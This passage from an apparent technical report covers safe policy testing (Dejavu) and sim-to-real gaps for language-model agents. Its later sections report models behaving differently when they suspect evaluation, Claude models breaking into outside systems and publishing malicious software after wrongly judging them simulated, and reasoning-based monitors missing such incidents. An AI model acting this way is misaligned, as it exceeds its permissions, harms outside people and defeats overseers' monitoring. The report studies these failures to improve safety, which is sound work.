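The ratios multiply, which makes long runs difficult to evaluate. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the baseline to take each action in a run, the run has a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, after 50 steps. If it is 0.9 times as likely, the weight is about 0.005. If each step's ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the weight always averages 1, but its variance grows from 0.64 after 50 steps to about 21,000 after 1,000. A few runs then dominate the estimate, and if none of them appears in the recordings, the candidate may look much safer than it is.

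Dejavu limits the weights in two ways. During training, a penalty keeps the candidate close to the baseline. The test also caps every weight, at about 2.7 in the experiments, because the statistical method requires a known maximum. Whenever the cap takes effect, it lowers the estimated cost, which can make the candidate look safer than it is.

### When the test stops

The recordings arrive in batches, and Dejavu checks the candidate after each one. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence bound would not allow this, because repeated checks give luck more chances. Dejavu uses a bound that holds for any number of checks, built from an imaginary series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the candidate's average cost is below some value m. After each run, the program multiplies the money by

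1 + b(m − Y),

where Y is the weighted cost of the run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and b is the size of the bet, which the program fixes before it sees the run. If the true average is m or higher, the money is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that the cost is below m. The upper bound on the candidate's cost is the point that separates the values of m ruled out in this way from the rest.

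The candidate replaces the baseline as soon as this bound, plus an allowance for costs after the recorded run ends, is at or below the limit. If the candidate has not passed this test after a set number of new runs, Dejavu rejects it.

A system that keeps improving will run many such tests, and if each had a 5 per cent chance of error, at least one error would eventually be almost certain. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed error budget α into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, whose total never exceeds α. With the budget of 0.075 used in the experiments, the first shares are 0.0375, 0.0125 and 0.00625. When a candidate passes, the share used for its test is added to the next test's share. In a long series of successes, the error level for each test therefore settles at about 0.048 instead of falling to zero. The first policy has a separate allowance of 0.025, so the probability that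 Dejavu ever deploys an unsafe policy is at most 0.1.

"Unsafe" here means that the expected cost is above the limit, so the guarantee does not exclude individual accidents. It also rests on several assumptions:

- The safety cost of a single step has a known maximum.
- The weights never exceed the cap.
- Nobody trains or selects a candidate using the current baseline's recordings or test results.
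- The first policy is safe.
- Runs are independent, start from the same distribution of states and take place in an environment that does not change.

### What Dejavu achieved on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 training runs each. The "real" environments were also simulations, and the training simulators were deliberately too optimistic. In IcyLake, for example, the agent's moves succeeded half the time in training but only 30 to 40 per cent of the time in the "real" one. The last column shows the average weight after capping, which would be 1 if the cap never took effect.

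| Benchmark | What has a safety cost | Limit | "Real" steps used | Weight remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 metres per second | 5 | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| PointGoal | Entering a hazard on the way to a goal | 8 | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| IcyLake | Stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

Dejavu met its guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI, an older test of the same general type, was also safe but hardly improved on the first policy. An algorithm that learned directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but often exceeded the limit. SPiDR stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. It used no "real" data for training, but Tangri and Calliess had to tune its penalty weight separately for each task with trial runs in the "real" environment.

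The last column shows that the assumption about the cap failed to some extent in every task. Tangri and Calliess give a formula for the largest error this can cause. If the remaining weight in HalfCheetahVelocity were 0.80 at every step, the test could underestimate the cost by as much as 20, four times the limit. The actual error was probably far smaller, since an error of 20 would require the maximum safety cost at every step. Still, the evidence that the deployed policies were safe comes not from the theorem alone but from separate measurements of their costs, which are possible in a simulation.

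The test also needs a lot of data. By the paper's lower bound, a HalfCheetahVelocity candidate with a true cost of 2.5 would need at least 835 recorded runs on average to pass at an error level of 0.02. A candidate with a cost of 4, still within the limit, would need more than 2,000 runs, but a single test could add only 1,024. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would need about 11 days of continuous operation to complete 9.57 million steps.

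Rare, severe accidents are even harder to test for. Suppose an accident has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and the limit is 0.001. Even a candidate that never had an accident would need about 21,000 runs to pass.

### Testing a lifted policy

Tangri and Calliess train their candidates in a simulator with the same states as the real environment, but the test also works for a policy from a reduced environment. For a lifted policy, the ratio at each step is

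π̄(a|φ(s)) / π(a|s).

The program only has to apply φ to each recorded state and look up the two probabilities. The estimate remains valid even though φ drops some variables, because the recorded costs come from the real environment. If the baseline sometimes slips on a wet floor, the estimate includes the costs of those slips even if neither the simulator nor the recordings have a variable for water, whereas SPiDR's penalty cannot account for them.

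If the policy gives commands to a low-level controller, as in the quadrotor example, the ratio compares the probabilities of the commands. The baseline must then use the same controller, because a different one would change what each command does.

The baseline must sometimes take each action that the candidate might take, or the recordings will contain nothing about that action's consequences. A policy trained from scratch in a reduced environment may also behave so differently from the baseline that the cap removes most of the weight. The designer can penalise such differences during training, but cannot calculate them in the reduced environment if the baseline uses variables that φ drops. It is easier to start with a baseline that also depends only on the reduced state.

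### The first policy

Dejavu cannot make the first real action safe, because it needs recordings of a policy that is already safe in the real environment. Engineers can check the first policy with the same statistical bound, but only by running it there. This check took 256 runs in HalfCheetahVelocity and PointGoal, where the first policies had trained in simulation under much stricter limits than the real ones. Tangri and Calliess chose how strict to make the limits by testing the policies under the worst conditions in the "real" range, but nobody would know those conditions in advance for a physical robot.

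People who operate the machine by hand may be safe, but the test requires the probability of each of their actions, which nobody knows. A slow, hand-written controller is a more practical starting point, but such controllers usually give the same command whenever the machine is in the same state, so their recordings contain no other actions to learn from. Engineers would have to add some randomness to the controller and then establish that it is still safe.

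## Language-model agents trained and tested in simulated environments

A language-model agent reads text, writes a command to a tool such as a customer database, and reads the tool's reply before choosing the next command. Before the agent acts on real systems, developers can train and test it in a simplified environment, such as a mock website, a sandbox (a computer closed off from outside systems) or a second language model that makes up the tools' replies. ToolEmu (2023) was an early use of this last kind of environment to look for risks. It let researchers see, for example, what an agent would do with a bank account without giving it access to a real one.

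Suppose an agent handles bookings for an airline. If it cancels the wrong reservation on a mock website, it changes one row in a database that a developer can reset. In the real environment, the same mistake makes a passenger miss a flight and a payment company send a refund, and another employee may act on the altered record before anyone notices. The mock website leaves out the passenger, the other systems and every lasting consequence. The harm depends on these, so developers have to write a substitute safety cost by hand, which covers only the harms they thought of. For example, they might assign a cost of 1 to cancelling without the customer's confirmation.

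### Four places where simulation and real use differ

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that software agents face the same transfer gap that roboticists have studied for years. (Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Language models are the best-known kind.) They define the gap for a policy π as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π),

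where ψ is any score, measured once in simulation and once in the real environment. They trace it to four parts of the decision process: what the agent observes, which actions it has, how the environment responds, and what earns a reward.

Their paper is mainly a research agenda. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), a group that overlaps with theirs, measured all four parts with 21 models. They added 22 kinds of disturbance to 199 short tool-use tasks, each based on a known fault in agent software or on an earlier study.

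| Part | Example of a disturbance | Typical fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The user's request contains typing errors | Under 5 points |
| Action | A second tool has the same name but the wrong settings | 10 to 20 points |
| Transition | The agent's first command returns a time-out | About 30 points |
| Reward | A costlier tool has a name that suggests it is cheap or fast | About 40 points |

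Both the clean and the disturbed tasks were test environments, so these figures measure the effect of moving from a clean simulation to a messier one. Larger models were not consistently more robust. In one model family, failing tools lowered performance by 29.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and by 39.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model.

The low figure for observation covers typing errors and rephrasing, but changing the language harms performance far more. Liu and colleagues reproduce error rates for five models that received requests in English, Chinese, Hindi and Igbo. GPT-5 made errors in 13.5 per cent of English cases and 28.5 per cent of Chinese ones. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate rose from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in Chinese values where the software expected English. All five made more errors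 in Chinese than in Igbo, which has far less written text to learn from, so poor comprehension is unlikely to be the main cause.

The "reward" disturbances are loosely named, since they change the text the agent reads about a tool's cost or speed, not the training reward. The benchmark does not test for harms that the mock environment never scores, which are the more worrying reward gap for safety.

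Zhou and colleagues also tried a form of domain randomisation by training a small model on disturbed tasks. Although the training included no failing tools, the drop in accuracy caused by failing tools shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points. They attribute this to persistence, because the retrained agent gave up less often after an error. But persistence is not always safe. One of the simulated errors is a server's refusal of access, which in real use may mean that the agent has no permission. The benchmark gives full credit to an agent that goes on to make the correct call after this error.

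### Practising with made-up tools

Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, trained agents by reinforcement learning without any working tools. The language model o4-mini received descriptions of the tools, the format of their replies, one example run and the interaction so far, and wrote simulated replies for the tools. At the end of a run, it also judged whether the agent had completed the task and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

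A simulator of this kind has to generate many details that it wasn't given. In one published example, an agent requested a customer's details that were not in the simulator's instructions, and the simulator generated a plausible address, date of birth and payment card.

The main test of transfer used OfficeBench, a set of tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. The agents practised on tasks that needed one application. Li and colleagues then tested them in the benchmark's own software on tasks that needed two or three.

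| Training of the same 7-billion-parameter model | Success with two applications | Success with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of simulated runs only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Imitation, then practice in the benchmark's software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Imitation, then practice with simulated tools | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Practice with simulated tools gave the better result. Li and colleagues suggest this was because the simulator's replies were more informative. When a meeting clashed with a lunch break, for example, the benchmark's software returned a short, fixed error message, while the simulator's reply described the clash. The crude soccer simulator similarly helped by making the task easier to learn.

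The advantage is small, about two or three tasks, since the published percentages suggest about 50 tasks in each group. The "real" environment was also benchmark software, not a system used in an actual office, and the scores measure task completion rather than harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulated replies may differ systematically from those in real use. For safety, the dangerous error would be a simulator giving a mild reply to a command that would have destroyed something in a real environment.

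*GenEnv* (2025) describes an earlier project in which agents trained on user interfaces simulated by a language model rivalled the ability of agents trained on real ones. But *EnvSimBench* (2026), which measures how accurately language models predict the effect of an action, finds a basic tension between generating text and following the exact logic of software. It tests models that have been given that logic, and cautions that environments with implicit rules need separate validation. Many of an office's safety rules are implicit. For example, few companies write down that an assistant should not read a colleague's private messages to finish a task sooner.

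### Agents that suspect a simulation

A quadrotor's policy can exploit errors in a simulator without having any concept of being in one. Language models, however, have learned from text about tests and simulations, and they often write in their reasoning that they might be in one.

The guarantee for lifted policies covers only policies that ignore the variables the projection drops, and one of those variables is whether the environment is real. An agent that guesses from small clues whether the environment is real can act differently in the reduced and full environments, even if the tools respond identically in both. This weakens the guarantee.

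Suppose an agent counts only real harm, and the limit on expected safety cost is 0.05. An action that is certain to do harm has a cost of 1. If the agent puts the probability that it is in a simulation at 0.97, it expects the action to have a cost of 0.03, which is within the limit. The agent may have good grounds for its estimate if every environment it met in training was simulated, but it would still be wrong when it first works in a real environment.

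Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96 per cent of cases.

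A model may suspect that it is being tested without letting this affect its choices. In its own audits, Anthropic examined signals inside the model to look for cases where it did affect them. Reviewers linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), objects that Anthropic says little about whether these choices became better or worse, or by how much.

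Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) found that six models at OpenAI all did worse on a test of whether agents respect warnings than at comparable moments in real use. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In Liu and colleagues' notation, G(π) was negative. The models did worse in the test even though they wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use.

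The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than their suspicion that they were being tested. Infobae reports that attempts succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when the model guessed the purpose correctly, but 22.8 per cent when it thought the purpose was to resist malicious instructions planted in its material. A model that believes this may mistake a genuine warning for a trap. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment to separate the two effects. Telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, while naming a correct or incorrect purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

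The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the comparison covered only six models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the test still had some value for comparing models, because those that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which a new model continues real past conversations, with identifying details removed. If a conversation involves tools, OpenAI uses a separate language model to simulate the tools' replies, based on a snapshot of the files and the replies from the original session. The new model can still recognize the simulation if these replies are inconsistent, and an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

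### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

An agent that mistakes a real environment for a simulation can harm people outside the test, while one that treats a simulation as real loses little by being cautious. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and outside systems installed it. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

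In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It instead diagnoses biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

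Two experiments support this diagnosis for Mythos 5. In the first, investigators restarted the model from various points in the recorded run with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the second, they showed individual tool replies to separate copies of the model, without the preceding events. These copies were much more likely to judge that the replies came from a real system.

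The other models went wrong in different ways. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it noticed its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. So correcting a model's belief about whether it was in a simulation would not always have been enough.

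The four incidents, all in test environments, show that such an environment can fail to contain an agent and that an agent's statements about its surroundings can be a poor guide to what it will do. They do not measure whether safety training in simulation transfers to real systems. To test that, researchers would have to train similar agents with and without simulated practice and compare their behaviour in real use. In the closest result in Anthropic's assessment, adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation kept out of training, which shows transfer only to another test.

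When the incidents were repeated safely in a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models behaved in such ways about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the lower rate to predict behaviour on real systems.

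Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) go further in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommending that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They investigated a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of UK AISI's own security tests. In simulated replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The same recommendation applies to automated monitors. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.
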